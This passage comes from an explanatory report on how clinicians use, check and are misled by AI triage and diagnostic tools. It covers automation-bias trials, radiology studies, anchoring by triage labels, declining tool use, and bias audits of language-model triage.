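In a fairer test, nurses would say how worried they are about each patient before seeing the tool's recommendation. Researchers could then check whether worry predicts deterioration in the next few hours among patients whom the tool ranks as low priority. If it does, overrides should help the low-ranked patients whom nurses are worried about.

Radiology offers some evidence that information a model lacks is valuable. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that gave radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI did not have, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

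Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen. For example, suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease, and a suspicious shadow raises the odds to 3 to 1. If the AI's prediction also favours disease by 3 to 1 but is based on separate evidence, the combined odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% probability. If the prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 75%.

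Triage nurses could easily count the same fact twice. For example, a nurse may be worried by a heart rate of 120 when the tool has recommended level 2 because of that same heart rate. A nurse who is worried by the patient's colour has a separate reason for concern, and should give it more weight when the tool disagrees. A short written reason next to the recommendation, like the one TriageGO gives, could help nurses tell these cases apart.

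### Physicians given wrong advice

Overrides improve on a tool only if clinicians notice its mistakes. Automation bias means following a tool's wrong advice, or missing something because the tool did not flag it. Researchers measure it by knowingly giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since only half of the suggestions contained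 errors, the loss in the affected cases was probably closer to 28 points.

The trial shows that training and a free choice about whether to consult the model did not protect physicians from its errors. It doesn't show that they would have done better with no tool, because the comparison group received error-free advice.

In an earlier trial, physicians had the opposite problem and made too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to work with or without a language model. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without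 it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a similar trial on treatment decisions, in which the model improved physicians' decisions, but they did no better with it than it did alone. Much stronger models have replaced those in these trials, so it is now harder for clinicians to improve on the tool by overriding it.

A warning about the particular case may help more than general caution. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, who received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with serious errors planted in the recommendations for three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgements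 of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is promising, but the planted errors may have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. Other models can spot an error that a researcher has inserted into one model's answer, but they are less likely to spot one they would make themselves. In the triage conversations that Srirag and colleagues tested, a majority vote failed because the models made similar mistakes. The trial also can't show how much each cue contributed, and the Swedish dispatch trial showed that colours alone don't guarantee that people will adjust their trust.

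All of these trials used written cases about diagnosis or treatment, with no patients waiting. A triage nurse has less time and fewer ways to check a tool's output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A physician can look up whether a suggested diagnosis fits the symptoms, but a nurse at the desk has no way to verify a predicted 3% risk of intensive care.

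### False flags and false all-clears on scans

A false all-clear is more dangerous for a radiologist to accept than a false alarm, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, in which 10 readers examined 60 mammograms. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of them. The median reader found 71% of those cancers (about 10) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it.

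Readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it, even on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers. In a published example, the AI marked three areas of a normal mammogram with scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

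The study was small, and its cases were hard enough that unaided specificity was only 21%. It was also not randomised, as every reader worked without AI first and with it six weeks later. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less attention to the cancers the AI missed (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). That difference seems too small to explain a 32-point drop, so readers probably also looked at some of the cancers and decided they were harmless.

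False flags misled radiologists looking for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. Half of the scans contained a false flag. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct AI marks to build their trust, then had them examine the AI's marks before the original images.

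Experience made a large difference, as it did in an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong advice | Aneurysm "certainly absent": no AI | Aneurysm "certainly absent": false flag |
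|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced aneurysm readers were as sure with a false flag as without one, while the least experienced recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of 30 false findings with the flag, compared with 9 without it. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong. The drop in their accuracy is measured against readings with correct advice, though, so part of it comes from losing that help rather than from being misled.

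Other studies from 2026 also found that wrong AI output misled less experienced clinicians more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases, but the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation remained stable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which wrong AI output misled the least experienced readers in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. When the researchers added heat maps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI, the rate among the least experienced fell to 20.0%. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in an earlier experiment, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who received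 biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them.

These results matter for triage because the most junior reader is often the first to read a case. Junior staff also gain the most when the advice is right, so the results don't mean that hospitals should keep the tools from them. In the Munich study, the least experienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%.

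In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), correct AI feedback raised X-ray readers' accuracy by 13.4 points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same whatever the tool's accuracy, a tool would improve the readers' overall accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so they would need a tool that was right more than about 42% of the time. Any tool a hospital would consider buying should be more accurate than that. But these thresholds only show when clinicians do better with the tool than without it. It is much harder for a clinician using the tool to do better than the tool alone.

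### Agreement in a working hospital

Clinicians in an experiment know that researchers are watching and that no patient depends on the answer. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) instead studied ordinary work at a large American academic health system, tracking 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. A worklist tool put an orange alert on scans in which it detected a blood clot in the lung and a grey mark on the rest.

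Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's all-clears and 84% of its flags. The share of flags they rejected fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations without an independent record of who was right. The high agreement with all-clears is also hard to interpret, because most patients scanned for a suspected clot don't have one.

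Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. Unlike in the experiments, radiologists' experience had no clear relation to how often they agreed with the tool. Those who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who hovered far less often and among those who hovered far more often, perhaps because the first group ignored the tool and the second scrutinised it.

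Follow-up scans are only a partial check on whether radiologists were right when they disagreed with the tool. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot despite the tool's all-clear and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared the clots.

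A human check adds most when the clinician and the tool miss different patients. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports that radiologists missed 12 brain haemorrhages and AI missed 45, with no overlap. The published sensitivities imply about 1,100 haemorrhages, so if the two sets of errors were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of only about half a case, and finding none is unsurprising. Together, radiologists and AI could catch almost every haemorrhage. But radiologists would have to recognise the 12 correct flags among many false ones, since the AI wrongly flagged 12.65% of scans without a haemorrhage. They would also have to keep searching unflagged scans as carefully as before, which the Nottingham readers did not manage.

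Checking also takes time, so in a busy department even correctly rejecting a wrong flag makes other patients wait longer. Weissflog and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer over scans that a haemorrhage tool had wrongly flagged. In the earlier reading-room example, 99 of every 1,000 scans were false alarms. Adding 74 seconds to each of these would lengthen the average wait across all patients from 40 minutes to about 43.

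### How a triage label reaches the physician

The emergency physician usually sees the triage nurse's decision before seeing the patient, because the complaint and triage level appear on the department's computer system. The level also affects how long the patient has waited and whether they are in a monitored bed or a fast-track chair. The physician therefore has an indication of how serious the problem is likely to be before asking any questions.

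In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) measured how much a few words at triage might anchor a physician's thinking. They examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments from 2011 to 2018. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath, which can be a sign of worsening heart failure or of a clot in the lung. In 4.1% of visits, the triage nurse mentioned heart failure when recording the reason for the visit.

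The table gives results after adjustment for differences between the patients, such as earlier clots, cancer and heart rate.

| | Entry mentioned heart failure | Entry did not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Physician ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
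| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including in the department | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians tested for clots about a third less often when the entry mentioned heart failure, yet these patients had clots about as often. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, their clot rate was at most about a fifth lower, too little to justify the drop in testing. The most likely result was that some patients were diagnosed later. Ly and colleagues don't know whether the delay harmed anyone, and they think anchoring explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis. Physicians found few of the clots during the visit even when the entry named only the symptom.

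The entries were not random, so the nurse's words may not be the cause. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the physician the same thing. The nurse may also have known something that the adjustment did not account for, such as swollen legs.

A low level recommended by an AI tool could have a similar effect. Suppose the tool recommends level 4 for a patient with early sepsis and the nurse accepts it. The physician then sees the patient in the fast track, among people with sprains and sore throats, and may look less hard for a dangerous cause. The physician is also supposed to catch the tool's errors, but this error has already influenced what the physician expects. After TriageGO's launch at Yale, many more patients reached a physician with a low level.

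This is an inference, since Ly and colleagues studied a diagnosis written by a nurse, not a triage level recommended by a program. "Heart failure" gives the physician an explanation for the breathlessness, whereas "level 4" only suggests that the problem is minor. The effect of a level could be weaker, or broader because it applies to every complaint. A department could find out by hiding the level from physicians for a random sample of fast-track patients and comparing which tests they order with and without it.

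Ly and colleagues suggest showing physicians the patient's symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis. For AI triage, a hospital could also show the nurse's own triage level next to the tool's. The physician would then know when the two differed and wouldn't mistake an accepted recommendation for an independent judgement.

Anchoring can also hide a tool's mistakes from the people who evaluate it. Physicians diagnosed clots during the visit about a third as often in patients whose entries mentioned heart failure as in the others, but the difference disappeared within 30 days. If a low triage level leads physicians to test less, the visit record will likewise contain fewer serious diagnoses, and the low level will look correct. Hospitals that check a triage tool's accuracy should therefore follow patients for some weeks after they go home.

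## What keeps clinicians using and checking the tool

Over time, clinicians may stop opening an AI tool, and then it has no effect. Or they may keep using it but accept its recommendations without thinking about them, and then nobody catches its mistakes.

Hospitals can detect disuse by tracking the share of eligible patients for whom a clinician opened the tool, broken down by week, hour of the shift and level of crowding. This measure doesn't work for a tool that displays its recommendation automatically, because the nurse may never read it. The agreement rate doesn't reveal disuse either, because a nurse who ignores a good tool will still agree with it about most patients.

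Unchecked acceptance is harder to detect. As with the radiologists' alerts for lung clots, a hospital can't tell from a falling override rate whether clinicians have stopped checking. A better record would include the level the nurse chose before she saw the recommendation and her level afterwards. A nurse who never changes her level is ignoring the tool, and one who always changes it to match isn't checking. A nurse who is checking switches more often when the tool is right than when it is wrong, which the hospital can judge later from outcomes. Response times also help, because nobody can think much about a recommendation they accept within a second.

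### SHAKED: from 68% to 30% in four weeks

SHAKED, developed at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, is a decision aid for emergency physicians built on several language models. According to AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026), a page from the hospital's supporters' organisation, it analyses the patient's history, symptoms and test results and suggests diagnoses and treatments. It also helps physicians decide who should have a CT scan first, and warns them about patients who may soon get worse.

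A pilot published in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool, SHAKED. The physician Yusuf Yeşil summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026). Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But physicians' use of the tool fell steadily from 68% to 30%. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

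Yesil blames fatigue, because the odds of a physician opening the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a physician who opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after five hours and 13% after eight. But hours on shift don't directly measure tiredness, and a department may also fill up as the shift goes on.

Fatigue also can't easily explain the fall in use over four weeks, since physicians rest between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which patients they could manage without help. The second explanation fits the finding that the odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

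Physicians often can't tell which patients they need help with, which weakens the case for selective use. AFORAM describes a team that was about to start the stroke protocol for a young woman when SHAKED flagged a complex dental procedure she had had two weeks earlier. She had acute gum inflammation. A team that is confident a patient is having a stroke has little reason to consult a tool.

The pilot's results are also more modest than the developer's claims. Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who led SHAKED's development, said in July 2026 that it had cut the time to admission by an hour and specialist consultations by 25 minutes (Hadar (2026), in ynet's *From an Apparent Stroke to Suspected Abuse*, in Hebrew). The pilot found no difference in length of stay, and its P value for consultations implies a plausible range from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, which excludes a 25-minute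 cut. Shelly may have been describing a different period or measure, but the pilot is the better evidence.

### Rising use in Kenya

At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, use of a language-model tool went up instead. The tool, AI Consult, comments on the diagnosis and treatment that a clinical officer has entered in the record. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who do much of the work that physicians do elsewhere. The results show how design affects use, but they can't show whether triage tools work, because AI Consult supports consultations and doesn't rank patients.

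Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version of the tool. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined 258,106 visits from February to October 2024 in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, during which use rose from 4% to 47%. Penda held several training sessions, and colleagues helped one another. When clinicians complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic, Penda added a one-paragraph summary. It became the most popular option, making up 61% of all requests.

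Even at the end, clinicians didn't press the button in more than half of visits. Some used it only for complex or unclear cases. Others complained of slow internet connections or recommendations for drugs unavailable in Kenya. Obong'o and colleagues warn that a tool that clinicians must choose to consult will miss the cases in which they are wrongly confident.

Penda therefore made the second version run automatically. It analyses what the clinical officer has entered, then shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial across the 16 clinics that randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without this version.

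Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had very different shares of each clinic's patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it, while another contributed 90 and 585.

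The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Experts also gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinical officers who had the tool.

The findings on alerts are the most useful for other kinds of tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and didn't follow 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That judgement may be somewhat harsh, because the officers had seen the patients and knew what they could afford. But displaying the advice automatically solved only part of the problem, because the officers received it and often didn't act on it.

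Lasting use doesn't prove benefit. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* reports a randomised trial of an aid for treating children with suspected sepsis. Clinicians described the aid as valuable and unobtrusive, and departments were still using it six months after the trial. Yet 39.0% of children in departments with the aid received antibiotics and fluid within an hour, compared with 38.9% in departments without it.

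### Getting the recommendation to the nurse in time

A recommendation is most useful if it appears before the nurse saves the triage level. If it comes later, she has to reopen the case of a patient she has already sent to the waiting room. The Kenyan experience suggests that it should also appear without a click.

When clinicians have to open a tool themselves, active promotion increases use. Ballard et al. studied a decision aid for emergency patients with a clot in the lung. Physicians opened it for 68% of eligible patients at hospitals where staff promoted it on site, and for 13% at the other hospitals. The promotion included gift cards as rewards, so use may fall once the rewards stop.

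Some hospitals remove the need for anyone to open the tool. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that automatically calls a hospital's rapid response team when a ward patient seems to be getting worse. After the alert was introduced, the team was called more often and fewer inpatients died. The study shows only an association, so deaths may have fallen for other reasons. The alert also removes a human check before the call, although the team can still decide on arrival that the patient is fine.

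### Alerts worth reading

Clinicians probably learn to ignore a tool that often raises false alarms, as the Copenhagen dispatchers seem to have done. Irrelevant suggestions may have the same effect. Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, interviewed 13 emergency physicians at a Canadian hospital where a physician sees patients briefly at triage. For the last hour of a shift, a researcher showed them a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses before they saw each patient. One physician dismissed a suggestion of blocked blood flow to the bowel in a 25-year-old, because anyone that ill would already be in the resuscitation room. Nine of the 13 judged the tool's quality by suggestions like this one.

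A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies. Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*, describe a Japanese compromise for aortic dissection, an alert that appears only if the predicted probability passes 9% or rises to more than four times the baseline risk. If the model is well calibrated, a patient at the 9% threshold has only about a one in 11 chance of having the condition. Ten of the 14 physicians who tried it called it easy to use and not interruptive. But the physicians were working on invented cases over a video link, so the study can't show whether they would still read the alerts after a month of false ones.

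### Showing the reasons

Clinicians often ask for an explanation of a tool's judgements. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 triage nurses in Shanghai. One nurse said she couldn't use a tool with confidence without knowing how it reached its judgement. Some of the Canadian physicians wanted to see the algorithm and evidence that it reduced errors.

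Nurses said in these interviews that they wanted reasons, but that doesn't show they would make better decisions with them. The reading experiments with explanations had mixed results. A reason is probably most useful when the nurse can check it at a glance. A nurse can compare "heart rate 130" with the monitor in a second, and may know that the patient has just run in from the car park. Most triage decisions don't leave time to read a chart of a dozen weighted inputs.

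### Committing to a level first

A nurse can enter a provisional triage level before seeing the tool's recommendation, then confirm or change her answer, so the recommendation still arrives before her final decision. This adds almost no time, because she has to choose a level anyway. It also produces the before-and-after record that a hospital needs to detect when nurses ignore the tool or accept its recommendations without checking them.

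The argument for having clinicians interpret a case before consulting the tool rests mostly on opinion. An Israeli conference panel in November 2026 discussed telling physicians to do this so that they don't simply approve the AI's answer (Hadar, 2026, *First Interpret Alone, Then Turn to AI*, ynet, in Hebrew). Some of the Canadian physicians feared that seeing the list first would bias them, while others thought it would stop them from fixing on one idea. Sibbald and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which diagnostic suggestions helped clinicians whether they appeared before or after the clinicians had studied all the information.

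That experiment concerned diagnosis, and the order might matter more for triage, where the nurse chooses one of five levels and has little time to reconsider. But people can become attached to an answer once they have entered it, so entering a provisional level first may also lead nurses to reject good advice. A department could easily test this by showing the recommendation before nurses enter their provisional level on some days and after they enter it on others.

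### The effort of overriding

A tired nurse has a reason to accept a triage level she doubts if accepting it takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation. Making both equally easy seems sensible, but this is supported only by reasoning and interviews.

Fear of liability may discourage clinicians more than extra clicks do. The Canadian physicians all opposed storing the tool's output in the patient's record. One worried about being held liable for dismissing a suggested diagnosis that turned out to be right. A nurse with the same fear might raise a patient's priority whenever the tool recommends it, which would increase overtriage. Keeping the output out of the record would reduce that fear, but investigators then couldn't find out what the nurse had seen.

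Very easy overrides also have a drawback. Clinical officers in Kenya, who were free to disregard the tool, ignored nearly a quarter of its red alerts. A hospital could therefore let clinicians make most overrides with a single click and require more only for downgrades from level 1 or 2.

### Learning what happened afterwards

A triage nurse often doesn't find out whether the patient she moved down to level 4 went home or to intensive care. Without that information, she can't learn when to trust the tool over her own judgement. In principle, a weekly list of her overrides with each patient's outcome would help.

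Direct evidence is also missing on what keeps clinicians using and checking the tool. Penda already gave clinical officers regular audits and feedback on their performance, whether or not they had AI, so the trial can't show what feedback adds.

Asking clinicians to rate the tool isn't enough to find its mistakes. Penda's clinicians rated 31% of the first version's answers and gave a thumbs-down to only 0.5% of those. Experts who reviewed the second version's red alerts judged 4.2% of the outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The two samples differ, but a clinician who accepts a wrong answer because it looks right won't give it a thumbs-down.

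### A check that fits into four minutes

Clinicians have very little time for any of these measures. Mao and colleagues put a triage assessment at three to five minutes, and the Canadian triage physicians saw 12 to 15 patients an hour. Penda's clinical officers had a median of 11 minutes per consultation.

The queueing formula for the reading room shows how much a short check can lengthen waits. Suppose 12 patients arrive per hour and one nurse takes four minutes to triage each. She is busy 80% of the time, and patients wait an average of 16 minutes to see her. The table shows what happens when she also checks the tool's recommendations.

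| Time spent checking | Average triage time | Nurse's load | Average wait for triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 30 seconds for every patient | 4.5 minutes | 90% | About 40 minutes |
| 2 minutes for one patient in ten | 4.2 minutes | 84% | 22 minutes |
| 2 minutes for every patient | 6 minutes | 120% | Grows until arrivals slow down |

If nurses spend half a minute checking each patient, the wait more than doubles, and some of the people waiting are sick and have not yet been triaged. A nurse who must check everyone carefully will either fall behind or stop checking. Nurses have time to check only a few patients thoroughly, such as those on whom the nurse and the tool disagree by two levels, or those the tool recommends moving down from level 2.

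Ballard et al. found that physicians were more likely to open their decision aid when the department was quiet, and some of the Shanghai nurses feared that a clumsy system would add to the pressure. Clinicians therefore seem to use these tools least when the department is busy, which is when the order in which patients are seen matters most. Results from a trial run in quiet hours, or with extra research staff, may not hold in a busy department.

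More staff would help in a way that better design can't, because a second nurse at the desk would make the half-minute check easy to fit in. A hospital could also have a senior nurse review only the serious disagreements, as Wong and Wong suggest, but that works only if the senior nurse isn't also covering the resuscitation room. If a manager uses a triage tool to justify cutting a post, the hospital loses staff time needed to catch the tool's errors.

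### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool for years may become worse at the work without it. The closest evidence is from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced physicians at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share of these colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

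A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. It compared two periods and had no group of physicians who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed. The periods covered only a few months, which is a short time for physicians who had done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and looked less carefully when there were none, a habit that would be easier to reverse than lost skill.

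Triage also differs from endoscopy because a triage nurse has to decide what to ask and notice how the patient looks, while an endoscopist searches a moving image. The nurse still does both if a tool recommends a triage level after she has entered the symptoms. She would get much less practice if a language model also conducted the interview.

Outside colonoscopy, there are mainly opinions about whether AI erodes clinicians' skills. In Shahaf (2026), *People Make More Mistakes*, a Hebrew article that ynet published in partnership with Rambam, SHAKED's developer, Shelly, compares the effect to what navigation apps have done to people's sense of direction. He proposes leaving one step of the reasoning to the physician. He has not shown that this preserves skill, and it would add effort to using a tool that physicians were already opening less.

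Trainees may be at greater risk, because they could come to depend on a tool before they have learned to work without one. The Canadian physicians disagreed about this too, with some thinking the suggestions would spoon-feed learners and others thinking they would broaden learners' thinking. At Penda, eight of the interviewed staff said the tool had taught them something. Obong'o and colleagues did not examine whether staff came to depend on the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call for research into which designs build skill and which weaken it.

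A hospital can measure the effect by recording the provisional triage levels nurses choose before seeing the tool's recommendation and comparing them each year with what happened to the patients. If those provisional levels become less accurate while the final levels stay as accurate as before, the nurses are losing a skill they will need when the computers go down.

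## Which patients are ranked too low

A hospital can know how often its nurses and its triage tool rank patients too low without knowing which patients they are. If the errors fall mostly on a small group, or on one kind of complaint, they hardly change the overall rate.

### Errors that disappear in the average

The visits that Sax and colleagues examined in California show how this works. Nurses assigned these levels without an AI tool.

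| Patients | Visits | Undertriaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,315,176 | 176,131 | 3.3% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 2,336,058 | 72,916 | 3.1% |
| Black | 800,984 | 32,078 | 4.0% |
| Taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug | 533,872 | 24,897 | 4.7% |
| In intensive care within the past 30 days | 41,512 | 2,366 | 5.7% |

Suppose a new tool doubled the number of undertriaged patients among those who had recently been in intensive care, from 2,366 to 4,732, and cut the number among everyone else by 5%. The overall undertriage rate would fall from 3.3% to 3.2%, and managers who saw only that rate would conclude that the tool had made triage safer.

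The table exaggerates some differences, because a group with more emergencies gives nurses more chances to miss one. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for age, vital signs, other illnesses and hospital, the risk of undertriage was still about 37% higher for patients with a recent intensive care stay, and 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients. Black men had a 41% higher risk than White women. Nurses also overtriaged Black patients slightly more often, so triage was less accurate for them in both directions.

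Comparing sensitivity within each group is fairer, but small groups have few critically ill patients. If a tool flags 40 of a group's 50 critically ill patients, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. One hospital may need data from years of visits to find out whether a tool works for such a group.

### One added detail

In October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas published a test of how stigmatising details in a patient's record affect language models' triage choices. Using emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, they paired patients who had looked about equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They then asked three open-source models which patient to see first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled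 triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). When the records contained only neutral clinical information, well over half of each model's choices were the patient who later got worse.

The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, who gives these results:

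- Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the model's choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. This label did harm with every model and at both hospitals.
- A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%.
- Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.
- Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

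The effects varied a lot between models, and 9.4% and 9.5% were the worst results. The design is still stronger than most tests of bias because the researchers knew which patient had deteriorated. Without that knowledge, a test can show that a model changes its answer when a detail changes, but not which answer was right.

The result on wording is harder to interpret because the paired phrases don't always state the same facts. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which differ in medical content as well as tone. But injecting drugs raises the risk of dangerous infections, which is a reason to see the patient sooner, so a model that moves the second patient down is wrong whether the tone or the content caused it.

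UT Southwestern compares the frequent-visitor result with the way emergency staff dismiss "frequent flyers". But in the Californian data, patients who had been to an emergency department in the previous 30 days were 14% less likely than others to be undertriaged. Staff may treat a patient with one earlier visit differently from one with 17 in a year, though.

### Swapping race and language

Other researchers change only a demographic detail in a patient's record and check whether the model assigns a different level. In October 2026, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues tested ten open models this way on 352 records of children, in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. Each model assigned an ESI level from the original record, then again after the researchers had added one phrase giving a detail such as the child's race or need for an interpreter.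 The researchers instructed the models in the prompt to ignore such details.

The table shows the share of children whose level changed when the phrase was added. The results are for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the researchers trained it on triage cases.

| Phrase added | Before training: less urgent | Before training: more urgent | After training: less urgent | After training: more urgent |
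|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Adding to the record that a child spoke English changed the untrained model's answer for 19% of children. Much of what the audit measures is therefore a reaction to any extra text, so the useful comparison is between one phrase and its alternative. Compared this way, the untrained model treated Black and White children almost alike and tended to rank children who needed an interpreter as more urgent. After training, the counts of Black and White children in the "less urgent" column were 9 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance.

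After training, the model still responded to added information. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it moved every child to a more urgent level. Larger models were not more consistent. Across all the added phrases, GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer 41% of the time, and so did MedGemma-27B-IT, a model built for medicine, mostly towards less urgent levels. Some of those phrases, such as arrival by ambulance, can be good reasons to change a level.

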